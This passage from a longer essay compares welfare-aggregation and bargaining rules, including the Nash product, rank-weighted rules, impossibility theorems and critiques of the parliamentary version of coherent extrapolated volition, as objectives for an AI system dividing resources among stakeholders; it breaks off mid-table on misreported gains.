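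Raising everyone's starting level together also changes the allocation. If all ten started at 200, the Nash product would give the utility monster all 100 units and leave the other nine at 200, because each extra unit would still raise the monster's level by a larger percentage than it would raise one of theirs. When people already have a lot compared with what is at stake, their levels differ by small percentages, so their priority weights are nearly equal and the rule behaves like the sum rule. Prioritarians usually apply their view to welfare over whole lives. A week's nursing hours would rarely change that level much, so the Nash product would offer little protection against a utility monster. A designer who counted only the welfare from this week's care would instead get equal shares.

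Suppose the system has to choose one policy for everybody. The present policy gives all ten stakeholders a welfare of 10, and an alternative would halve the welfare of nine of them and raise the tenth's. Under the Nash product, each halving cancels one doubling, so the alternative scores higher if it multiplies the tenth's welfare by more than 2⁹, or 512. At γ = 2, no gain for the tenth, however large, justifies taking more than 10% from each of the other nine.

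The hard-to-help stakeholder poses the opposite danger. If the present policy leaves the nine at 10 and the tenth at 0.1, halving the welfare of the nine is acceptable under the Nash product only when the tenth rises above 51.2. At γ = 2, a rise to 0.11 is enough.

Chen and Hooker regard it as an anomaly that extreme inequality can be as good as equality under the Nash product. For two people, welfare levels of 0.1 and 1,000 are as good as 10 each. They add that the problem doesn't arise when γ is below 1. But at γ = 0.5, levels of 0 and 40 are as good as 10 each. A much smaller gain for one person then makes up for the other losing everything, which is worse for anyone worried about utility monsters.

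Something similar happens when people either receive a benefit or don't. Chen, Hooker and Leben modelled selections for job interviews, university places and mortgages. The rule selects the people whose transformed utility would rise most. If everyone starts at the same level, these are the people who gain most, whatever the value of γ, so a single indivisible treatment would go to the utility monster even under leximin. If a disadvantaged group starts lower, a high γ favours its members even though they gain less. In the interview scenario, members of this group were less likely to be hired after an interview, but when 60% or 80% of all applicants could be interviewed, the rule selected every member of the group once γ was high enough.

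A lottery can share a benefit that cannot be divided by giving each person a chance of receiving it. If ten people start at zero welfare and only one can be treated, a system that maximises the product of their expected welfare gives each a one in ten chance of treatment.

### Weighting people by rank

Generalised Gini rules set priority by each person's rank instead of their level. The system sorts the stakeholders from worst off to best off, multiplies each level by a fixed weight that is larger for lower ranks, and adds up the results. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such rules with the thought experiment Rawls and Harsanyi used, in which people don't know who they will be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak thinks people in that situation should give extra weight to the worse possibilities without considering only the worst one.

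Suppose the lowest position has a weight of r and all the others a weight of 1. (Strictly, each weight should be slightly larger than the next.) Moving a unit of the resource from the nine to the tenth stakeholder, who is worst off and gains a from it, adds r × a to the score and subtracts 1. If a is below 1/r, the transfer lowers the score, so the tenth gets nothing. If a is above 1/r, the transfers continue until the tenth has caught up with the others.

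With r = 10, a tenth stakeholder who gains 0.01 per unit gets nothing, because the rule helps this person only if they gain more than 0.1 per unit. Someone who gains just over 0.1 gets nearly 53 of the 100 units, which leaves the other nine with 53% of the welfare they would get from an equal share. With r = 2, the nine always keep at least 91%. The γ family has no such limit, because the rate (uⱼ/uᵢ)^γ grows without bound as the worse-off person's level approaches zero.

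Rank weights also don't need a zero point, since adding the same constant to everyone's welfare raises every outcome's score equally. They limit how much welfare others can lose for each unit of welfare one person gains, but not how much of the budget that person can take in total. If the tenth person starts at −50 and gains 0.2 per unit of budget, then at r = 10 they receive the whole budget and still end at −30.

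These weights don't stop the utility monster. Once the monster is the best off, moving one unit to it, taken evenly from the other nine, lowers the weighted sum by the average of their weights, which is 2 when r = 10, and raises it by 100. To prevent this, the weights must keep falling all the way up to the best-off position. If each position has half the weight of the one below it, then with ten stakeholders the lowest position has about nine times the average weight of the others, and the average weight of the lowest nine positions is about 114 times that of the highest. A tenth stakeholder who gains 0.01 per unit then gets nothing, and one who gains 100 gets 0.11 units, so neither version of the example ends in capture. But this protection fails abruptly. A monster who gains 113 per unit gets about 0.1 units, while one who gains 114 gets all 100.

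One objection to rank weights is that the welfare of people whom a choice doesn't affect can change which option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with weights of 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off. A policy would raise Able from 50 to 54, lower Baker from 100 to 90, and leave Rick's welfare unchanged. If Rick is at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If Rick is at 10, Able is no longer the worst off, and the policy lowers the score from 230 to 228. Rick might live on another planet, so it seems odd that his welfare should matter to a choice that affects only Able and Baker.

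The objection is serious for a system with many stakeholders, because the system would need to know about all of them to make a decision that affects only two. Rules in the γ family avoid this problem. Adler accepts that unaffected people should make no difference, but thinks this requirement is more open to dispute than the Pigou–Dalton principle, which rank-weighted rules do satisfy.

### Choosing γ by its results

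Chen and Hooker can find no obvious meaning for γ apart from its role in the formula, so a designer would probably have to choose its value by looking at the divisions it produces. The optimisation researchers Özgün Elçi, John Hooker and Peter Zhang recommend judging fairness rules in this way. Their 2025 book examines the solutions that different rules generate, as Miller reports in *A New Book, The Structure of Fair Solutions, Reshapes Optimization by Putting Fairness First*. One test could be whether a rule avoids capture. The choice would still involve moral judgments, such as that the nine should keep at least half the welfare an equal share would give them. Nozick and Arrow used judgments of the same kind to criticise the sum rule and maximin.

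However, γ also determines the outcome in cases where nobody captures anything. If Parfit's numbers are taken literally, someone who is confident that Nagel should choose the city needs a γ above about 1.9. At that value, the hard-to-help tenth receives about half of the resource. Someone who finds that share excessive has to give up one of the two judgments or use a rule outside the γ family. A rank-weighted rule with r = 6 satisfies both judgments, because it selects the city by 80 to 79 and gives the hard-to-help tenth nothing.

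Designers also cannot choose one γ that will always be safe, because the safe range depends on how much the stakeholders' gains differ and on where zero lies. If they adjusted γ whenever the list of stakeholders changed, the priority between two people would depend on who else was on the list. That would abandon Parfit's idea that the importance of a benefit depends on its size and on how well off its recipient is, but not on how that person compares with others. In some cases, no γ prevents one individual from taking nearly everything. In Chappell's example of the being in constant agony, concern for how well off individuals are and concern for how much they gain both favour giving it the resources. If Chappell is right about that case, a rule that prevented the capture would be mistaken.

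The Nash product is the obvious choice for a designer who wants to avoid capture in both versions of the example. It is also attractive when there is no common unit of welfare, because multiplying one person's utilities by 100 multiplies the product for every outcome by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. So nobody can become a utility monster just by rescaling their utilities, although other false reports may still benefit the person who makes them.

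But a rule that is unaffected by a change of scale is also unaffected by a real difference in gain. In deriving the rule, Nash assumed that rescaling one person's utilities should never matter, and Chen and Hooker point out that this arguably excludes the comparisons needed to assess fairness. The Nash product gives the tenth stakeholder 10 units whether those units produce 1,000 units of welfare or 0.1. Even people who strongly oppose capture may think this difference should affect the division.

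Designers can also compare policies without first choosing a value of γ. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a method for building a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of aggregation rules. In the example of the hard-to-help stakeholder, a portfolio covering the whole family of rules would include divisions that give that stakeholder anything from nothing to 92 units. Someone would still have to pick a division, but they would know what all ten stakeholders would get.

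## Whether any rule can avoid both problems

A designer who finds no safe value of γ could look for a different rule. Economists have studied whether any rule, including those not yet discovered, could do better. They list conditions that a good rule should meet and ask whether any rule can meet them all. "Utility" again means welfare, measured on one scale for everyone.

### Two demands

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man called Jones who is trapped under fallen equipment in a television station's transmitter room and keeps getting agonising electric shocks. The station can free him only by going off the air for 15 minutes during a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks it should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

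His case supports a requirement that economists call non-aggregation, under which a large gain to the worst-off person outweighs a tiny loss to each well-off person, however many there are. Sakamoto, who quotes the case, thinks this matters for ethnic minorities, people with disabilities and patients with rare diseases. No rule in the γ family meets the requirement at a finite γ. Suppose the worst-off person would rise from 10 to 20 while each well-off person fell from 100 to 99.99. Under the Nash product, this change is an improvement only if there are 6,931 well-off people or fewer. At γ = 2 the limit is about 50,000, and higher values of γ raise it further.

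The second demand, aggregation, is that larger gains to enough other people should outweigh one person's small loss. Maximin and leximin violate it, which is why the hard-to-help stakeholder can capture them.

The two demands don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of capture. When a rule violates non-aggregation, the winners are a crowd of people who each gain very little. A utility monster gains a great deal, so non-aggregation doesn't protect against it. A proof that no rule meets both demands therefore wouldn't show that capture is unavoidable. Equal division avoids capture by definition, and the Nash product gives equal shares in both versions of the ten-stakeholder example. The theorems concern only how far a rule can protect the worst-off person from a crowd without letting that person capture the rule.

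### Fleurbaey and Tungodden's theorem

The theorems combine the two demands with some standard conditions:

- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Weak Pareto:** an outcome that is better for everyone is better. (Strong Pareto adds that an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses, and that two outcomes are equally good if they are equally good for each person.)
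- **Pigou–Dalton transfer:** a lossless transfer of welfare that narrows the gap between two people doesn't make things worse.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which person has which level.
- **Replication invariance:** copying everyone the same number of times doesn't change the ranking. If levels of 1 and 5 are at least as good as 2 and 3, then 1, 1, 5 and 5 are at least as good as 2, 2, 3 and 3.

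In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden prove that no ranking can satisfy both non-aggregation and aggregation along with transitivity, weak Pareto, Pigou–Dalton transfer and replication invariance. The sum rule and leximin both satisfy the last four conditions. Anyone who accepts those four and non-aggregation has to give the worst-off person full priority, as maximin does. The theorem uses a very weak version of aggregation. Asheim and Zuber (2018) point out in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* that it only has to hold for one population size, and that the loss it allows one person to bear can be as small as we like.

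Fleurbaey and colleagues prove a related result without assuming weak Pareto or Pigou–Dalton transfer. They illustrate it with 500 people, of whom 100 start at 0 and 400 at 200. Suppose raising one poor person to 3 outweighs a loss of 1 to each of the 400. If the system does this once for each poor person, it ends with 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100, and every step counts as an improvement.

Now suppose a group of five faces two possible outcomes. In the first, one person is at 0 and four are at 200. In the second, one is at 3 and four are at 100. Suppose also that aggregation ranks the first outcome higher, because one person's loss of 3 brings each of the others 100. The original 500 people are a hundred copies of this group, so by replication invariance the first outcome must be better for them too, which contradicts the conclusion reached through the 100 steps.

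The steps cause trouble because non-aggregation applies to one rescue at a time. If 1,000 people needed rescuing from the transmitter room one after another, each viewer would lose 250 hours of television. Someone who is sure that Jones should be rescued may be much less sure that all 1,000 should be.

### Sakamoto's theorem

Sakamoto proves that the conflict can arise even without replication invariance or Pigou–Dalton transfer if aggregation takes a stronger form. Under this form, which he calls quantitative aggregation, gains to some fixed number of people are enough to outweigh one person's small loss, however large the rest of the population is.

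Suppose one person is at 10 and 33 others are at 100, and that a ranking follows two judgments:

- A gain of 10 to the poorest person outweighs a loss of 3 to each rich person.
- A gain of 2 to each of three people outweighs a loss of 1 to one other person.

The system applies the first judgment once and then the second eleven times. Each use of the second makes the poorest person worse off and benefits a new group of three.

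| Stage | Poorest person | Each of the other 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 |
| After the first judgment | 20 | 97 |
| After eleven uses of the second | 9 | 99 |

Each step follows one of the two judgments, so by transitivity the last outcome must be at least as good as the first. But all 34 people are worse off in the last outcome, so by weak Pareto it must be worse.

These numbers are a special case because the rich get back 2 after losing 3. If the second judgment required gains of 5, they would finish at 102 and there would be no contradiction. The general proof uses a longer chain that begins with several poor people. For example, two people might start at 10 and 66 at 100. The system raises each poor person to 20 in turn, which brings the rich down to 94. It then lowers each poor person to 9 in eleven steps, and each of the rich gains 5 once. Everyone again ends up worse off,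 with the poor at 9 and the rich at 99.

Weakening the second judgment only makes the chain longer. Suppose a loss of 1 were acceptable only if it brought a gain of 300 to each of a million others. The same argument would work with 101 poor people and about 1.1 billion rich ones, provided the rich started with enough to stay rich throughout.

But the two original judgments are compatible in a small group. Suppose a rule for a group of ten counts welfare below a poverty line of 25 four times as much as welfare above it. Raising the poorest person from 10 to 20 then adds 40 to the score, while the nine others' losses subtract 27. Taking 1 from the poorest subtracts 4, while three others' gains add at least 6. A multiplier that satisfies both judgments exists for groups of up to 21 people, but not for larger ones. A system with a short, fixed list of stakeholders may therefore be able to satisfy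 both judgments, while one with millions of users can't.

### How leximin follows from a modest demand

The version of non-aggregation in both theorems applies only between very poor and very rich people. Sakamoto also considers a strong version without such thresholds, under which, for any gain to one person, some smaller loss is worth imposing on any number of people who remain better off than that person. He proves that leximin is the only transitive ranking that satisfies this version together with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance, even though the condition seems modest because the loss can be as small as we like.

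To illustrate the proof, suppose two people could have levels of 2 and 3 in outcome A, or 1 and 100 in outcome B. Leximin ranks A above B. Suppose also that a gain of 0.8 to a worse-off person outweighs a loss of 0.01 to each better-off person.

1. Copy B 9,750 times, so that 9,750 people are at 1 and another 9,750 are at 100.
2. Raise the poor one at a time from 1 to 1.8. Each time, every rich person loses 0.01.
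3. At the end, the poor are at 1.8 and the rich are at 2.5. By strong non-aggregation, this is at least as good as the copies of B.
4. In 9,750 copies of A, the corresponding levels are 2 and 3, which is better for everyone. The copies of A are therefore better than the copies of B.
5. By replication invariance, A is better than B.

If the acceptable loss were smaller, the argument would need more copies. Sakamoto's intuitive explanation for this effect of replication invariance is that one person's influence on the ranking shrinks in proportion to the size of the population. One person's gain can therefore outweigh losses to any number of others only if that person has absolute priority.

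An older way to derive leximin uses a condition called Hammond equity. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) defines it for two outcomes, x and y, that differ only for persons i and j. If

yⱼ > xⱼ > xᵢ > yᵢ,

then x is at least as good as y. In other words, any gain to the worse-off person justifies any loss to the better-off one, as long as the better-off person stays ahead. Outcomes A and B are a direct example, with A as x and B as y. When one person's loss exactly equals the other's gain, the condition reduces to Pigou–Dalton transfer. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) traces Hammond equity to a weaker axiom that Sen proposed in 1973. Combined with anonymity and strong Pareto, it leads to leximin.

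Opponents of leximin can easily reject Hammond equity, because for two people it is nearly the same as leximin. Sakamoto's derivation is a more serious challenge, because many people who find leximin absurd would accept strong non-aggregation on first hearing.

### Letting the size of the population matter

Without replication invariance, some rules can meet both demands in some form. The best known is the geometric Gini rule, which gives each position twice the weight of the next better-off one. For three people the weights are 4, 2 and 1. The lowest position always has more weight than all the others combined, so a gain to the worst-off person outweighs an equal loss to each of the others. The rule also meets the weak version of aggregation, because the others' gains always outweigh a small enough loss to the worst-off person. With ten stakeholders, weights of this kind prevented capture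 in both versions of the example.

Fleurbaey and colleagues show that duplicating every person can reverse the rule's ranking. With two people, the rule ranks levels of 3 and 10 above 5 and 5, by 16 to 15. With two copies of each person, it ranks 5, 5, 5 and 5 above 3, 3, 10 and 10, by 75 to 66.

The rule becomes extreme in large groups. With 34 people, the worst-off position has 8.6 billion times the weight of the best-off one. Sakamoto shows that the same problem arises in larger groups even when the weights differ much less between positions. Suppose each position has 1.01 times the weight of the next better-off one, and the rule applies to the square root of welfare. The rule then ranks keeping a million people at a welfare of 100 above an outcome in which one person drops to 90, 999 stay at 100 and 999,000 rise to 300.

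Asheim and Zuber identify which weights of this kind allow a rule to meet both demands. The second-worst position must have some weight, and each position's weight must be at least a fixed fraction of the combined weight of all the better-off positions. Halving the weight from each position to the next satisfies this, but weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on don't fall fast enough. They concede that every rule they recommend can still favour a slight gain to the worst-off person even when it causes large losses to many others, if enough people occupy the positions in between.

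Sakamoto suggests changing the aggregation demand instead. Under his ratio aggregation, the people who gain must make up a fixed share of the population, such as a fifth, rather than a fixed number. He shows that a ranking can satisfy this together with non-aggregation, anonymity, strong Pareto and Pigou–Dalton transfer. His example has the form

V = λ × (sum of uᵢ − θ for everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average of all uᵢ),

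where θ is a poverty line and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that can depend on the size of the population, n. Shortfalls below the line count in full, but each person contributes only 1/n to the average. Welfare below the line therefore counts 1 + nλ/(1 − λ) times as much as welfare above it.

This resolves the conflict in the example of the 34 people. Suppose a gain of 2 to each of a fifth of the population, instead of to each of three people, outweighs a loss of 1 to one person. A multiplier of 0.35n then satisfies both judgments for any population size n. But priority for the poor then grows with the number of people. Welfare below the line counts 3.5 times as much as welfare above it in a group of ten, and 350,000 times as much in a group of a million.

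Suppose an AI system allocates nursing hours in ten separate clinics, each with ten patients. In every clinic, one patient is below the poverty line and gains 0.1 units of welfare per hour, while the other nine are above it and gain 1. The system multiplies the poor patient's gain by 3.5, so an hour given to that patient scores only 0.35, and the others get the hours. If the clinics merge, the multiplier rises to 35 and the same hour scores 3.5, so the system gives the hours to the ten poor patients until they reach the line. There are still nine better-off patients for every poor one, so the reversal can't be explained by a change in anyone's share of the burden.

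Opinions differ on how bad this is. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling but admit that a given degree of inequality might seem more alarming in a large population because more people suffer from it. Asheim and Zuber think the condition may be less attractive when populations can vary in size. Designers have a practical reason to keep the condition, because without it the number of people they enrol in a system could change how the system treats each of them.

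Sakamoto also worries that his rule could sacrifice one person for everyone else. He imagines a populous nation called Omelas, with λ at 0.2 and the poverty line at 0. The rule gives a score of about 140 if one person is at −100 and everyone else is at 200, but only about 80 if that person is at 0 and everyone else is at 100. The rule violates neither demand here, because non-aggregation protects people only against tiny gains to others. Sakamoto suggests limiting how much well-off people's welfare can add to the score, but then even large gains for them would add almost nothing.

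### Absolute priority below a poverty line

A rule can also keep replication invariance and aggregate only when the people who gain remain below a poverty line. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe rules that minimise the total shortfall below the line and use welfare above it only to break ties. These rules satisfy strong Pareto, Pigou–Dalton transfer, replication invariance and non-aggregation.

They also retain some of maximin's absolute priority. A very small gain to one person below the line can justify bringing everyone else down to it. With the low-gaining tenth stakeholder, the result depends on where the line is. If the system counts plain shortfalls and the line is at 10 units of welfare, everyone gets 10 units of the resource. If the line is at 5, the nine get 5 each and the tenth gets 55. If it is at 1, the nine get 1 each and the tenth gets 91, which is capture. A low poverty line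 thus protects the nine much less than a high one. (Giving extra weight to deeper shortfalls would change these figures.)

### Partial aggregation and cycles

Scanlon and other philosophers think that the number of people affected should count in some cases but not in others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, observes that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, and that many would also save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. He proposes a principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, to explain both judgments.

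According to *On Limited Aggregation*, Voorhoeve's principle gives everyone with something at stake a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The system then adds up the relevant claims on each side and helps the side with the larger total. A minor harm is too weak to be relevant against a death, so even a billion minor harms are not counted against one.

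This is attractive, but it can lead to cycles. A minor harm may be relevant against a moderate one, and a moderate harm against a serious one, even though the minor harm isn't relevant against the serious one. Enough minor harms can then outweigh some moderate harms, and those moderate harms can outweigh a serious harm, but the serious harm outweighs any number of minor ones.

Fleurbaey and colleagues work through a numerical cycle for a related model, based on ideas from Nagel and Scanlon. In this model, people have a complaint about an outcome if they would do better in the alternative. The size of the complaint is the difference between the square roots of their two welfare levels, which gives extra weight to the worse off. The better outcome is the one whose largest complaint is smaller. Suppose three people could have the following levels:

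| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 25 |

When A is compared with B, A beats B because the largest complaint about A is 0.25 and the largest about B is 1. When B is compared with C, B beats C because the largest complaint about B is 0.88 and the largest about C is 1. But when C is compared with A, C beats A because the largest complaint about C is 1 and the largest about A is 1.13. So whichever outcome the system chooses, another one beats it.

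An objective that gives every outcome a fixed score can't represent this ranking, because the ranking is cyclic. Designers could instead let the scores depend on which options are available, by comparing each person's welfare with the best they could get from any available option. With all three options available, the system would choose B, because B and C tie on their largest complaint, which is 1, and B's second-largest is smaller. If C becomes unavailable, the third person's complaint about A shrinks and the system switches to A, so removing an option it wasn't going to choose changes its decision. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that the impossibility returns if a rule must avoid such reversals. Two of the three think a rule must avoid them, and one disagrees.

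Liao and Lim object that current versions of partial aggregation judge claims by their relative strength, and propose a fixed threshold instead. The philosopher Joe Horton argues that partial aggregation gives unacceptable results when a sequence of decisions involves risk. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the problem arises even without risk, and rejects the principles about choice over time that produce it. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts a related oddity, that when two groups each lose to another group, merging the losers and merging the winners can reverse the result, but argues that this isn't devastating.

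These replies may satisfy someone who faces one emergency at a time. They are less reassuring for an AI system that makes thousands of decisions about the same people, because losses too small to count in any one decision can add up to a serious loss for each person.

### Accepting one of the tyrannies

Designers who keep all the standard conditions must give up one of the two demands. If they give up aggregation, the hard-to-help stakeholder can capture the objective. If they give up non-aggregation, they can use the sum rule or a rule in the γ family, but enough trivial gains will outweigh a disaster for one person. For example, a change that saves 100 million users one second each saves more than three years in total, and a system might treat that saving as a reason to let someone come to serious harm.

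Someone who only wants to prevent capture by a single stakeholder has good reason to give up non-aggregation, since the winners would be a crowd rather than one person. Giving it up still has a serious drawback, because the loser may be the person with the least.

The theorems don't rule out protecting that person in other ways. Fleurbaey and colleagues assume that only the distribution of benefits matters, and set aside rights and consent. A designer could therefore prohibit some harms outright and use an aggregation rule to choose among the remaining options. If the prohibition covered leaving anyone in Jones's position, no number of viewers could outweigh it. But if the designer still wanted the rule to meet both demands among the permitted options, the conflict would return.

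## Threats and false reports

In the examples so far, the designers knew what every stakeholder wanted, and the stakeholders accepted whatever the rule gave them. Real stakeholders may want to harm one another, and they may lie about what they want. In this section, "utility" means strength of preference. In the ten-stakeholder example, each person wants only their own welfare unless stated otherwise, so utility and welfare are the same.

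### Two bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory begins from a disagreement point, the outcome that follows if the parties fail to agree. Let dᵢ be the utility that party i would get there. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

among outcomes that leave nobody below their own dᵢ. This is the Nash product, with the disagreement point as zero. John Nash proved that no other solution meets four conditions: no alternative is better for everyone, parties in identical positions get identical results, rescaling someone's utilities changes nothing, and removing an option that wasn't chosen changes nothing.

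The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up the last condition. For each party, it takes mᵢ, the most that party could get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. It then selects the best outcome in which

(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

is the same for everyone, so that each party achieves the same fraction of their greatest possible gain.

Suppose that nobody gets anything if the ten stakeholders fail to agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives each stakeholder 10 units, so all of them, including the hard-to-help tenth stakeholder, reach 10% of their maximum. The Nash solution gives the same shares, as the Nash product did when everyone started at zero.

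The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ when one party can use more than another. Kalai–Smorodinsky works like maximin, with each party's outcome measured on a scale from their fallback to the most they could get. If two people share 100 units and only the second can use more than 50, Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the first 33 and the second 67, while the Nash solution gives them 50 each.

### The disagreement point decides the outcome

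With linear utilities, the Nash solution gives each party their fallback plus an equal share of what remains. If the tenth stakeholder would keep 50 units if bargaining broke down and the others would get nothing, the tenth ends up with 55 units and the others with 5 each. With a fallback of 90 units, the tenth gets 91. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same results.

A threat works the same way. Suppose the tenth stakeholder has no fallback but would inflict a loss of 50 units of welfare on each of the other nine if talks failed. The Nash solution again gives the tenth 55 units, because avoiding the threatened loss counts as part of what the nine gain from agreeing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is more resistant, giving the tenth 38 units.

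An AI system that combines preferences doesn't hold real talks, so its designers have to invent the disagreement point. Several obvious choices fail:

- **What each person could secure alone.** Game theorists often use the payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the others do. For Alice, this means a world in which everyone else does their best to make her life terrible. It ensures that almost any agreement is an improvement, but it treats not being tormented as a concession for which Alice owes something in return.
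- **A world without people.** If one person prefers that nobody exist, every other outcome is worse for that person than the fallback. No agreement can then improve on the empty world for everyone, so the empty world is the solution.
- **What people would do without an agreement.** Their behaviour may have several stable patterns, and the designers would have to pick one. When a system is choosing a policy for everybody, it is also unclear which actions each person could take instead.

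Equal division is a natural fallback when there is a resource to divide. If utilities are linear, it is also the final result, because nobody can gain without someone else losing. It does not help in choosing a single policy.

A more elaborate definition uses imagined worlds that each lack one of the stakeholders. In each world, the others get the bargaining solution for their smaller group. A stakeholder's fallback is the worst result they would get in any of these worlds. The same definition sets the fallbacks within each smaller group, and so on until only one person is left, who gets whatever they like best.

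Suppose nine people want only to exist, while the tenth wants as few people as possible to exist. The fallback for each of the nine is a world without them, worth 0. The tenth's fallback is a world with all nine, worth −9. If each of the nine exists with probability p, the Nash product is p⁹ × (9 − 9p), which is largest when p is 0.9. The tenth no longer gets the empty world, but everyone else still faces a one in ten risk of not existing. Nobody can improve their fallback by making threats, because fallbacks are defined without reference to threats. The main drawback of this definition is that designers have to predict how people would fare in worlds where some of them don't exist.

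### The parliament and the hostile minority

Another possible fallback is the equal lottery over who decides. It has a role in one version of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for the goal of a very advanced AI. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that they would agree.

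The parliamentary version handles remaining disagreements with a procedure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested for a person torn between moral theories. Each human has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote as if a random draw among the votes would settle the matter. No draw takes place, but the assumption forces majorities to compromise. It also lets a small group that cares strongly about one issue, such as cruelty to animals, concentrate its influence on it.

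In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg argues that the same assumption rewards people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else deserves the worst punishment possible. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the other delegates offer them something better. The other delegates must treat even one such vote as a real risk, so they agree to a guaranteed but lesser punishment. The fanatics' delegates represent what the fanatics sincerely want, so the fanatics aren't bluffing and don't have to make a threat.

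A version with ten people shows how the bargaining works. Nine of them want the same policy, which would give each of them 10 units of welfare. The tenth wants only to harm them, and gains exactly as much utility as each of them loses. If the tenth's favourite policy would leave each of the nine at −h, the lottery is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × h = 9 − 0.1h

to each of the nine. Any certain outcome that is better than this for them is worse than the lottery for the tenth. If the system can produce every level in between, 9 − 0.1h is therefore the only certain outcome that both sides' delegates would accept.

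| Each of the nine under the tenth's favourite policy | Each of the nine after bargaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| −90 | 0 |
| −1,000 | −91 |
| −100,000 | −9,991 |

The tenth has one vote out of ten in every row, and only the severity of the harm changes. If extra harm mattered less and less to the tenth, both sides could gain from a deal, and the nine would do somewhat better than the table shows.

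An equal lottery is a poor benchmark here because it gives the tenth stakeholder a chance to do things to the others that no fair share of a resource would allow. By that benchmark, the tenth has captured nothing, since the other nine get exactly what the lottery is worth to them.

Hostile people could also demand resources in exchange for restraint. Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's point in a note added to Arbital in 2023. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start from such a lottery.

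The argument depends on how bad an outcome can be. For a single fanatic among 8 billion people to have the same power, the worst outcome would have to be about 8 billion times as bad as the best is good. Cederborg assumes that a powerful AI could always devise something worse, and Chappell's view that suffering has no plausible upper limit supports this assumption. People whose preferences set a limit on how bad an outcome can be would be less vulnerable. Fanatics might also stop wanting to punish others if they knew more and thought longer, though the argument requires only a few who would not.

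### Repairs to the parliament

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg rejects two repairs. One keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for actions that make some people better off and nobody worse off. He objects that among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, will make someone worse off. For example, one person may find it intolerable that an AI exists and leaves heretics unpunished, while the heretics object to being punished. Delegates would then have no actions to vote on. Designers could avoid this by naming one default action that is always allowed, but the AI might then never be able to do anything else.

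The other repair drops the lottery and counts votes in the ordinary way. A tiny group of fanatics would lose its power, but a united majority of 51% could do whatever it liked to the other 49%, even if it cared only slightly about doing so. Cederborg observes that in ordinary politics such a majority would hold back for fear of civil war. It would not have that fear if a powerful AI could carry out its wishes without loss or risk to the majority.

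Cederborg's own suggestion is that the AI ignore any preference about a person, Steve, unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. This would stop the fanatics' delegates from voting for Steve's punishment, so Steve's delegate would no longer have to make concessions to them. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule's terms would be enough.

Some preferences seem harder to filter. A fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment saves Steve's soul, and someone has to decide whether this counts as concern for Steve's well-being. Many ordinary preferences, such as a wish for quiet streets, also restrict other people without being about anyone in particular. The filter seems to work best against open malice, the case in which the lottery does the most damage.

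### Altruists who lose out

Benevolent preferences cause a different problem, which Cederborg's filter would leave in place. Suppose all ten stakeholders gain 1 unit of welfare per unit of the resource. Nine of them care about every other person's welfare 10% as much as their own, while the tenth cares only about themselves. A system that adds up all these preferences counts the selfish stakeholder's welfare 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times and each other stakeholder's welfare 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8 times. The sum rule therefore gives all 100 units to the selfish stakeholder.

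The sum rule leaves the nine altruists worse off than equal division would, even counting the pleasure they take in others' gains. Equal division would give each of them a utility of 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19, while the sum rule gives each 0.1 × 100 = 10. In some other cases, altruists do need less for themselves because they are happy to see others do well.

Diminishing returns make the result less extreme. If welfare rises with the square root of the amount received, the tenth person gets 11% of the resource. But if the designers also rescale each person's concerns to add up to 1, so that everyone has the same total weight to give, the tenth person's share rises to 21%, because the altruists spread their weight over ten people while the tenth keeps all of theirs.

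Designers could count only what people want for themselves. This would protect altruists from getting a smaller share and exclude malicious preferences, but it would discard much of what people care about, including parents' wishes for their children. If a system counts concern for others, an altruist can get a larger share by pretending to have none.

### Claiming to gain more or less

Under most of the rules compared so far, people can also benefit by misstating how much they gain from the resource. For the γ family, each person's share is proportional to a^((1−γ)/γ), where a is the gain per unit that the system believes they have. Suppose ten stakeholders really gain 1 per unit, and one of them lies:

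| γ | Liar's share after claiming half the true gain | Liar's share after claiming double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum rule) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| 1 (Nash product) | 10% | 10% |
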